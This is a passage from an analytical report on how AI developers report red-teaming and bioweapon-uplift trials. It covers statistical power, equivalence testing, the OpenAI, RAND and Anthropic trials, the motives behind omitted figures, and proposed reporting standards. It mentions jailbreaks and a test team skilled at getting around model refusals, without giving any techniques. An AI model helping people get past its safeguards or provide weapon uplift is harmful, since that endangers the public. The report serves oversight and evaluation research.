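| "Models gave novices less than a threefold uplift" | Yes, for these tasks and models |
| "Models gave novices no meaningful uplift" | Yes if "meaningful" starts at threefold, no if it starts at twofold |

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" but came with "a modest performance benefit". "Substantially" is as vague as "meaningful", but the same paragraph gives the counts and intervals, so readers can apply their own standard. A system card that repeated only the first half of the abstract's sentence would be literally accurate but would omit the benefit.

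Even the supported summaries have limits. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because people are getting better at using language models and the models are improving.

### "Not significant" and "shown to be small"

A nonsignificant result can mean that the model didn't help, or that the trial was too small to detect the help it gave. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, which required about 75 people per group if the success rates were 18.8% and 40.4%. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%.

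The real success rates were much lower. Using the internet group's rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. If language models had almost doubled the number of novices who finished, roughly two out of three trials like this one would have shown no significant difference.

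The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.645 for 95%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430 people per group.

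| Success rate without and with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 2,430 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 5% and 25% | 46 | 76 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. At that power, Hong and colleagues had about enough people to detect a fivefold uplift from a 5% baseline, but only about a tenth of those needed to detect a doubling. Even at 80% power, detecting the 1.42-fold uplift they estimated, from a 6.6% baseline, would take about 1,500 people per group.

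To show that an effect is small, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider unimportant, and then check whether the data rule out anything beyond it. Vaccaro and colleagues want this test to replace claims of "no significant difference". Hong and colleagues' main result passes on the side that matters for safety with a margin of five, but fails with a margin of two. Even the 90% interval usually used for this test, which is narrower than a 95% one, has an upper limit of about 2.3 here.

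A small trial is more likely to find "no significant difference", but it will probably fail an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any uplift is smaller than a set margin. If a model gave no help at all and 5% of people succeeded without it, showing that the uplift was less than twofold would take about 490 people per group. A developer could still pass easily by choosing a generous margin, so the margin needs a published justification. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

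### Earlier trials and the sentences they became

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. The average accuracy score of GPT-4 users was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students. OpenAI summarized this as "at most a mild uplift".

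"At most" should mean an upper limit, but 0.88 is an average, and with 25 people per group the true difference could be considerably larger. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. Its correction for running many tests made detection harder still, because such corrections usually require stronger evidence from each test to avoid false alarms. If OpenAI counted every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, it ran 50 tests, and each difference had to reach P < 0.001. To have an 80% chance of passing, a difference would need to be about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for a single test at the 5% level.

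OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also wrote that in this field, missing a danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm, which is an argument against its correction for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues made no such correction across their four secondary tasks, and the cell-growing result among regular attenders would not have been significant if they had. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing P values both with and without the correction.

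OpenAI called its trial result inconclusive and asked for research on how large an effect would matter. A forum post about the trial was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

For RAND, Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three people to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Eight specialists scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans averaged 3.30 for teams with a model and 3.52 for teams without one, a difference of −0.22 (P = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95% interval for that difference from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better.

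The researchers found that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a model. They tested this with three extra teams. One, whose members were skilled at getting around models' refusals, received the highest score of any team, 5.24, but fewer specialists scored its plan, and the plan did not go through a review that had lowered the other scores. The researchers credited the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not the model. Two teams without much experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. Differences this large between teams could easily hide a small effect of the models. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the comparison partly measured its safeguards.

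RAND's trial is better evidence for a different claim, that none of the plans was good enough to carry out. All of them scored below 7, where the "satisfactory" range begins. An uplift of 0.8 points, the upper end of the interval, would not have brought the average plan near 7.

As others repeated the result, a comparison of scores for written plans became a statement about the risk of attacks, and the uncertainty disappeared. Mouton and colleagues wrote of "no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans", and added that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. RAND stated in its abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of biological attacks by anyone other than a state. The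 news site DailyAI wrote that "ChatGPT isn't going to tell you anything you can't already Google".

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, with or without a model. Vaccaro and colleagues list a statistically significant uplift of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, and uplifts of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that were not significant. They found no published sample size, so readers cannot tell whether Sonnet 4's result was not significant because the model helped little or because few people took part. An earlier trial, reported in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a significant uplift of 2.1.

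Ho and Berg (2025) write in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that they could not make sense of Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk, which was five times the internet-only score of 25%. That is 125%, which no model could reach if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

Anthropic wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" rather than claiming that the uplift was small. As a precaution, it applied the stronger protections of ASL-3, a tier in its safety policy. Like an equivalence test, this approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's judgement without the sample size and the scoring scale.

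### A proposed standard for uplift trials

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine published results like these. Four were published without a sample size and four without an effect size, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 trial released its data. They propose that every trial include a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. If the model scores as well alone as it does with a person, the person may just be passing on its answer. They also want researchers to register trials in advance through a secure system run by government AI safety institutes, which would keep sensitive methods private.

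They argue that their ratio makes studies with different scales comparable, but a ratio makes sense only if zero on the scale means no ability. They list RAND's result as 0.94, which is 3.30 divided by 3.52 on a scale that starts at 1. If RAND had numbered the same nine grades from 0 to 8, the ratio would be 0.91. A plan that scores 6 also isn't necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 3.

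The ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, and as a reason for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, it may be due to chance. If 6.6% of novices can do a task unaided, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a control group of ten has about a 51% chance of including nobody who can.

Large trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores. The predictions would depend on past trials, and nine studies with different tasks and scales are a weak basis for them. Their paper is a position paper, and the figures in its worked example of matching safe tasks to dangerous ones are illustrative.

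### Whether biology tests show risk at all

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined eight developers' biology evaluations in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had already reached or passed expert scores on most of the public ones. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is reassuring but a high one is hard to interpret, because answering questions is not the same as doing the work. They could say little about most of the other evaluations because developers had published few details. They accept that some details could help attackers, but doubt that this explains every omission, such as leaving out the range of possible scores.

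Sceptics object that making a weapon requires hands-on skill that people learn only by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The tests addressed neither objection. Ho and Berg think both have some force, but not enough to dismiss the risk. They conclude that the tests do not provide strong evidence that models can help amateurs make biological weapons, but that nobody can rule it out, so they consider Anthropic's precaution largely justified. A developer could quote either part of that conclusion and omit the other.

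In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND published their paper the year after its own trial found no significant difference. Both can be right, since examples can show that a model gives dangerous guidance without showing that people do better with it than with a search engine.

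Hong and colleagues provide mixed evidence on the first of the sceptics' objections. As the sceptics would expect, strong benchmark scores did not lead to a significant advantage in the laboratory. But more than half of the novices without a language model learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, far more than the researchers had anticipated, so hands-on skill was less of a barrier to that task than they had assumed. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where the language models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Those were errors of knowledge, which later models may not make. A developer who cites the trial to support "no meaningful uplift" for a 2026 model assumes that the new model makes the same mistakes.

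## Why developers publish summaries instead of numbers

Developers have most of the figures missing from their system cards, so leaving them out is a choice, though it may be a habit that nobody has revisited. Developers have explained part of that choice themselves. Critics, and some developers' employees speaking anonymously, have suggested less flattering motives. Even a sincere explanation from a developer may not account for a particular missing figure. The motives suggested by others could explain every omission, but that wouldn't show that they are true.

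### Reasons that developers state

OpenAI's red-teaming staff cite information hazards. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and they recommend tightly controlling who sees such findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) adds attention hazards, meaning that a report may alert would-be attackers that a model is worth trying even if it doesn't tell them how. Lee (2024) wrote in *No Safety Without Standards* that the release of red-team data had been limited for fear of handing adversaries a blueprint.

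This is good evidence that developers have the worry, since they put it in writing under their own names, but weak evidence that the worry explains the missing counts. The hazards they describe come from content, such as a jailbreak, a technique or a detailed account of how an attack would unfold. Ahmad and colleagues do not suggest that a headcount is dangerous. OpenAI published the number of GPT-4o's external testers in the model's system card and again in answers collected for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme through which companies describe their safety practices. For GPT-5 it published the total testing hours as well.

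Secrecy has a downside even for techniques. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) cites the history of computer security, where an active research community with access to products has tended to make them more robust. The paper acknowledges that security researchers still argue about when public disclosure is worth the risk, and reports that AI developers have told some researchers to redact parts of their findings.

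Another reason is that a bare number can mislead, because red-team results come from small groups of people doing different things. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Ji and Shea-Blymyer conclude from interviews with 17 practitioners that reporting is inconsistent because the work is qualitative and depends heavily on context. Chouldechova and colleagues, who objected to careless comparisons of attack success rates, all work at Microsoft, so the objection has support inside the industry. OpenAI similarly warns about comparing scores between its own cards.

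Red-team findings are hard to measure, but there is little evidence that this explains the missing numbers. Ji and Shea-Blymyer's practitioners find the work hard to standardise, yet they still want more reported about it. They agreed that reports should cover the threat model (who might do what harm, and how), the details of the method, the harms that testers elicited and whatever would help someone fix them. Findings also go out of date as a model changes, but that is a reason to publish them with dates and model versions rather than leave them out.

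Developers also have to protect methods and honour contracts. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it is sharing more about the confidentiality and publication terms that govern its work with outside testers. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers, OpenAI answered in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

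Contract terms can affect which results are published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Its options for making this tolerable to developers include non-disclosure agreements, which some AI evaluations already use, and exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Suppose ten developers agree to an evaluation, the evaluators find something serious at four of them, and three of those four withdraw. The public would see seven reports, one with a serious finding, and might conclude that 14% of developers have such problems, when the evaluators had found them at 40%. The paper gives no example of a developer using an exit clause, but readers who see only clean reports would need to know whether one existed to interpret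 them.

Confidentiality is a limited excuse, because a developer whose contract keeps a tester from publishing the hours worked can agree to release the total.

### Reasons that others infer

Card writers may run out of time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, write that companies produce model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules". They add that several in-house teams and outside evaluators often do the testing under intense pressure, which raises the risk of errors. They cite journalists and commentators for this and report no interviews of their own. This is fair evidence of haste but does little to explain why a particular figure is missing. Haste is also no excuse after release, because developers can revise cards. OpenAI, for example, added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card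 six days after the model came out.

The best evidence about reputation comes from developers' staff, though they were discussing other kinds of tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models for evaluations of topics such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and scored each topic from 0 to 3. A score of 1 meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for a problem, so "no egregious concerns" would probably have earned a 1. Reports from industry averaged 0.56.

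The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said companies had mostly stopped reporting environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". The scores fit that account. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, although the first figure covers only four models. Companies had already shown that they could report these costs. Another interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only when they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required.

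Ten anonymous interviews are a small sample, and Reuel and colleagues left out tests of dangerous capabilities such as biosecurity. Reputation also seems to have worked the other way in one case. Companies gave the most consistent attention to sensitive content such as hate speech, and interviewees linked this partly to fear of public embarrassment. Users will see a model's offensive answers, but they are much less likely to discover that twelve people tested it when a hundred should have, so the same fear does not push a company to publish the headcount.

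In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect developers to hesitate, for a similar reason, to publish stress-test results that point to weak safeguards on the models they use in their own research and engineering. They also raise the possibility that a company forced to publish unfavourable findings will avoid looking for them. Publishing the hours spent on testing would partly answer this objection, since a company that stopped looking would have to report fewer hours.

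Publishing numbers is riskier when rivals publish none. Charnock and colleagues argue in their paper on embedded assessments that if independent scrutiny stays voluntary, companies that take part accept reputational and legal risks while those that refuse are shielded. The same would hold for red-team counts. Suppose the developer in the invented campaign published its 48 successes, 7 of them moderate. A rival whose testers had 400 moderate successes could still write "Red teaming found no severe concerns", and a hurried customer would probably rank the rival as safer. The argument about incentives is sound, but neither it nor the example is evidence that any developer has reasoned this way.

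Some critics suspect developers of selecting the findings that flatter them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this suspicion as a possible objection to relying on model cards but does not test it. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries, including that of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Such cases show that companies sometimes hide safety data, but not how often AI developers do.

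Developers may also leave numbers out by accident. *Silent Revision* (2026), which studies unannounced changes to AI companies' safety frameworks, considers whether the people who list the changes record the ones they intended and miss those they did not notice. This would produce gaps in no particular direction. System cards could have the same problem, since their writers may describe what the launch decision depended on and never think to include the headcount. If this fully explained the omissions, impressive figures would be missing as often as unimpressive ones. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of external testing for GPT-5 and 200,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks on Astra, but no hours for the four organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra. That looks more like selection than forgetfulness, though three cases from one company are weak evidence.

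Legal exposure is the least well supported of these motives. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They infer that an evaluator's records could also end up in court. The case did not involve an AI developer or a published safety claim, and it gives no reason to think that a precise sentence in a system card is riskier than a vague one. A number left out of the card would also remain in the developer's logs, which a court might still order it to hand over.

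### Which reason excuses which omission

A "yes" in the table means that a reasonable reader could accept the reason for withholding that item. The last row shows when concern for reputation would explain an omission without excusing it. Legal exposure has no row because the Capital One case isn't relevant to any of the six items.

| Reason | Headcount | Hours | Attempts | Success rate | Severity counts | Techniques |
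|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | No | No | No | Briefly | Briefly, if any are severe | Yes |
| Small or non-comparable samples | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Release deadline | No | No | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly | Briefly |
| Confidential methods and contracts | No | Rarely | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reputation and silent rivals | Explains a low figure | Explains a low figure | Explains a low figure | Explains a high figure | Explains high counts | Explains little |

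Knowing that 12 people spent 480 hours and made 1,920 attempts does not help an attacker get past a safeguard. A success rate is slightly more revealing. At 2.5%, about one attempt in 40 works, which might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but the rate does not identify the requests or methods that succeeded. Attackers could infer from a count of three severe findings that there is something worth finding, but the count loses most of its value to them once the developer has fixed the problems. A count of zero has no such value, and the developer has already disclosed it by writing "no severe concerns". Information hazard is therefore weakest as an excuse for omitting numbers from summaries that report a null result.

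Unlike numbers, the details of an attack technique can help someone carry it out. A developer can reasonably withhold them until it has fixed the weakness, and sometimes for longer, since a fix may not stop every variation.

A small sample is a reason to publish the sample size, because readers who don't know that only 12 people made the attempts may give the result too much weight. Developers have a better excuse for withholding the success rate from open-ended probing, since some readers would compare it with another company's rate even if warned that the two aren't comparable. Disagreement between reviewers only partly excuses withholding severity counts, because a developer can publish both sets of grades. None of these reasons justifies withholding a technique.

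Developers can't blame a deadline for leaving out the number of testers, because they know whom they invited before testing begins. They usually know the hours soon after testing ends, especially if they pay testers by the hour. Other details take more work, because developers have to go through logs to count attempts, decide what counts as a success to calculate a success rate, have reviewers grade severity, and write up techniques for publication. These tasks could delay a figure by some weeks, but OpenAI counted and sorted 179 submissions from its biology specialists before it released ChatGPT agent.

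Contracts and trade secrets protect red-teaming techniques well, but they are a weaker reason to withhold numbers. A company that sells red teaming may regard its collection of attacks as its main asset. It might also want to hide how many hours it billed, because a customer could use that figure to work out its price, but the developer can publish the total for all its vendors. Publishing the number of testers does not reveal their names. Attempts, successes and grades describe the developer's own model, and the developer can ask for permission to release them when it signs the contract.

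Fear of looking bad can explain a gap in any of the first five columns, depending on the figure. Because it can explain so many gaps, it is hard to disprove and shouldn't be accepted by default. Unlike the other reasons, it implies that developers will publish figures showing large efforts or few problems and omit those showing small efforts or many problems. Outsiders can't test this properly while the omitted figures stay hidden. For missing headcounts and hours, though, the only other remaining explanation is habit.

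### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The tiers the Forum published in March 2025 are the industry's most direct response to the hazard problem. They apply to biological safety evaluations, including red teaming, and reflect preliminary thinking across the Forum's member companies. Under the Forum's precautionary rule, information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard.

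Tier 1 is for the public. It includes the research question, the general type of test, the models tested, the participants' background, example tasks, the main findings at a high level and the study's limitations. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, who would see full threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis of the results. Tier 3 is private to those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer or a relevant government agency, and covers specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. The Forum would allow details of specific weaknesses to be shared more widely after a fix or a set period, and suggests 12 months.

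Applying the tiers to the invented campaign produces a patchy public account.

| What the developer holds | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| 12 testers | Not listed; their expertise and experience are public |
| 480 hours | Not listed |
| 1,920 attempts | Not listed |
| 48 successes, a rate of 2.5% | Public as a high-level finding, with detailed analysis for trusted networks |
| 41 low, 7 moderate, 0 severe | Overall risk level public, with detailed analysis for trusted networks |
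| How the 7 moderate findings worked | Private until fixed, or for a set period |

A developer could follow these guidelines and still publish "Red teaming by biology specialists found no severe concerns". The sentence gives the type of test, the testers' background and a general level of risk. The Forum leaves the first three figures off the list but does not forbid them, and it is hard to see why they would belong in a restricted tier.

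Parts of Tier 1 come close to requiring these numbers. The Forum wants public reports to explain how evaluators calculated quantitative results in enough detail for others to assess them critically, and nobody can do that for a rate without its denominator. It also wants public reports to mention concerns about statistical power, which nobody can judge without the sample size. In a footnote, the Forum says it may be appropriate to publish how many hours evaluators spent enhancing a model, for example by giving it extra tools to bring out its abilities. If those hours are safe to publish, the hours red-teamers spend probing a model should be too.

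The Forum treats disclosure of several categories of information as dependent on the test result. For instance, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test had revealed an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should be more open about everything when they make an "inability safety claim", meaning a claim that a model lacks some ability. They reason that there is less to hide when the ability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. "No meaningful uplift" is a claim of this kind, so on their view it should come with the most detail, though developers tend to publish it without any.

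If developers disclosed clean results in full and withheld alarming ones, withholding would itself suggest alarming results. A regulator used to full accounts would have reason to worry the first time a developer sent two vague lines. Economists have studied how far this kind of inference can go.

### When silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate 1981 papers, that withholding information about quality can lead others to assume the worst. Suppose that red-team campaigns last anywhere from 0 to 1,000 hours, with every length equally common, and that readers have more confidence in longer ones. Readers first assume that a developer who gives no figure spent the average, 500 hours, so every developer who spent more than that gains by publishing. Once they publish, readers infer that the silent developers spent between 0 and 500 hours, and assume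 250. Those who spent more than 250 then publish, and the process repeats until only developers who spent almost no time remain silent, so readers should treat a missing figure as close to zero.

The result depends on conditions, and relaxing them shows how much the inference weakens. Suppose that publishing has some cost $c$, measured in hours of lost credit. If everyone below $x$ hours stays silent, readers credit them with $x/2$ hours on average. The developer exactly at the boundary gains nothing either way, so

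$$x - c = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad x = 2c.$$

If disclosing a campaign's length hurt a developer as much as reporting 100 fewer hours, developers would leave every campaign shorter than 200 hours out of the cards. Readers would then assume that an undisclosed campaign lasted about 100 hours, which is still far below the average.

Readers must also believe that the developer has the figure. Suppose a quarter of developers never counted their hours. A developer who did count can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who didn't. In this example, developers who counted would stay silent if they had spent fewer than 333 hours. Half of the silent group would have no count (averaging 500 hours) and half would be withholding one (averaging 167), so readers would assume 333 hours for any silent developer. Silence would still lower readers' estimates, but much less than if every developer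 had counted.

Headcount and hours come close to meeting these conditions. Developers almost certainly know the figures and could easily publish them, and readers broadly agree that more testing is better. OpenAI has not said how many hours the four outside organisations spent on Astra, so readers have some reason to suspect a modest effort, a suspicion that OpenAI could remove by publishing the number.

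Success rates and severity counts meet the conditions less well. A success rate of 2.5% could come from a robust model or from weak testers, and a long list of moderate findings could mean a dangerous model or an excellent red team. Because readers disagree about which figures are good news, a developer with a sound model cannot be sure that publishing them will help. Publishing is also riskier, because press comparisons may omit the conditions under which a figure was measured. Some developers may also lack a usable count of attempts because their reporting forms collect only findings.

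Grossman and Milgrom also assume that disclosures are verifiable, so a seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Outsiders can't inspect a developer's logs. The testing organisations could contradict a false headcount, unless their contracts prevented it, but they would be less able to check a total that included other teams.

Readers must also draw the inference and act on it. Otherwise developers lose nothing by staying silent, and the process never starts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, suggests that readers aren't doing this. According to *Silent Revision*, the index shows transparency declining after an early improvement, whereas pressure from sceptical readers should have raised it. The index covers much more than red teaming, so this evidence is only indirect. But it fits what Reuel and colleagues heard about evaluations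 being run when they help sell a product. Buyers who don't ask about testers' hours give developers no reason to publish them, and when no developer publishes them, even a careful buyer has nothing to compare.

### Laws that ask for summaries

Some disclosure laws now use the word "summary". California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act will require confidential quarterly summaries on the same subject. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about such use. A short statement without counts might therefore satisfy the California duty as they describe it. This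 does little to justify unquantified summaries in public system cards, because the summaries required by law go to officials and concern models used inside the company, not red-team results at release. Other duties could lead outsiders to examine the figures behind a summary. The European code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

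## Proposals for a minimum set of published numbers

When a law asks for a summary without specifying its contents, developers decide what to include. Researchers have drawn up lists that would narrow the choice, and five lists published since 2024 apply at least partly to red-team results. Some are for planning an exercise, some are for grading a system card, and one shows how much can be concluded when testing finds no problems. A developer could follow any one of them and still omit figures that are essential under another.

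### Who tested, for how long and with what access

Five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the earliest of these lists in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). They first examined six real exercises, five by AI companies and one at the DEF CON hacker conference, and found no shared standard for reporting the results. Organisers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, while OpenAI and DeepMind released some examples from theirs. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on subject experts.

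The list is a bank of questions for organisers, in three phases.

| Phase | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before testing | Which version of the model, with which safeguards? What is the threat model? Which weakness is the exercise looking for, and how much risk is acceptable? What counts as success, and compared with what? |
| During testing | How many testers are internal and how many external? What are their expertise, incentives and likely blind spots? How much time and computing do they have? What instructions, access and tools? |
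| After testing | Which reports will exist, and who will see them? How much time, computing, money and expert help did the exercise use? How successful was it by the original criteria? What are the fixes, and who is responsible for them? |

Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to justify withholding or delaying any details, but they do not ask for the number of attempts or the number of findings at each grade of severity. Their question bank is mainly a planning tool, so an organiser could answer every question without publishing anything.

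The questions about time and instructions came from problems in the six exercises. In one, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily, and left harder areas unexplored. A published total of hours would not have revealed this. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports that disclosure of instructions varies widely. Some researchers publish them in full, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

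Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template for any evaluation that supports an audit, including red teaming. They built it from 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. The template has three general principles: evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. It also has six specific features:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and track record;
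- what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, computing, time and funding they had;
- how the developer chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how outsiders can request corrections.

Evaluators can report their backgrounds anonymously and as a group, so the template does not require names. Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to specialist guidance for the details of a particular method, such as how to report a benchmark score.

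They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each feature, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 0.35 on access and resources, with thirteen giving no information and seven a minimal amount, and 0.15 on how developers chose and paid evaluators. A report could earn a 2 by explaining that evaluators had skipped a step, so low scores reflect missing information rather than small budgets. Government institutes did not do much better than companies. Their three reports scored 0, 1 and 1 for access and resources, and all three scored 0 for how evaluators were chosen and paid.

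A 2023 US executive order told the Commerce Department and other agencies to develop guidelines for AI red teaming. Feffer and colleagues criticized the order's definition of red teaming for not settling how to document or report the risks found. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. Their 2025 survey does not cover anything standards bodies have issued since.

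### Counts and the uncertainty around them

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, covers numbers in much more detail. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a checklist of up to 23 questions for each benchmark. The questions cover the threat, the test's construction and grading, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, its performance, the baselines and the interpretation of the results. They assess how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

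Version 1 of the standard has an appendix with preliminary guidance on uplift trials. McCaslin and colleagues consider red teaming a different method that raises many of the same issues, and they planned to update the standard over time. Much of the checklist could already apply to red teaming.

| STREAM item | Equivalent for a red-team campaign |
|---|---|
| Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability | The finding that would have delayed the release |
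| Model version and active safeguards | The same |
| Number of test items and runs | Number of attempts, and of testers who made them |
| Agreement between human graders | Agreement between reviewers on severity |
| Average and best scores | Number of successes, and the most severe one |
| Human baseline | An earlier model, or a positive control |
| Example question and answer | Often too dangerous to publish |
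| Time allowed to interpret results before release | The same |
| Notable disagreements over interpretation | The same |

The last two items would be especially useful for red teaming, because a campaign that ended the day before a release could hardly have influenced it, and a disagreement over one severe finding could change the whole summary. The largest gap is information about the testers. STREAM has questions about human graders and the people who set the human baseline, but none about how many people attacked the model or for how long, because software runs a benchmark.

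Kaur, whose formulas for null results have appeared throughout, offers the only one of the five lists made specifically for a red-team result that found nothing. It has 22 fields, which a developer completes once for each category of harm and each model. They include:

- the harm, the threat model, the testing procedure and the unit that counts as one trial;
- the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, and the number of answers per prompt;
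- how alike the trials were, and the sample size after correcting for it;
- an exact upper bound, and another that allows for similar trials;
- the smallest effect the test was built to detect, fixed in advance, and the chance of detecting it;
- the strength of evidence required, with the costs and starting odds behind that choice;
- how often the procedure finds harm in a model known to have it and in an acceptable one, and the resulting likelihood ratio.

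The remaining fields cover how closely the test resembles real use, whether the model resists rephrased prompts and unfamiliar kinds of attack, and whether the harm is too rare for any feasible test to detect. A developer also has to state the strongest claim the test supports. If a harm is suspected to occur once in 10,000 attempts and 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the strongest claim is that the rate is below one in 174. Kaur wants developers to publish that claim instead of reporting that they observed no harmful answers.

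Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold the necessary data is plausible for the counts, and about five of the fields can be calculated from others. It is less plausible for the rate at which testers report harm in an acceptable model. Some fields suit testing with set prompts better than testing by people. The number of answers per prompt, for example, has no clear meaning in a conversation that lasts an afternoon. The template has no fields for headcount, hours or severity. A developer could record the headcount by treating each tester as one trial, but only if the testers worked separately.

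### What the lists share

The fifth list comes from Ji and Shea-Blymyer's interviews with 17 practitioners. It has four items: the threat model, methodological details, the harms that testers elicited, and information that helps someone fix them. A developer could report headcount, hours and attempts as methodological details, and severity grades with the harms, but could also cover all four items without giving any figures.

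In the matrix, "possibly" means that an item would fit under one of these broad headings.

| Item | Feffer and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Staufer and colleagues (Audit Cards) | Kaur | Ji and Shea-Blymyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
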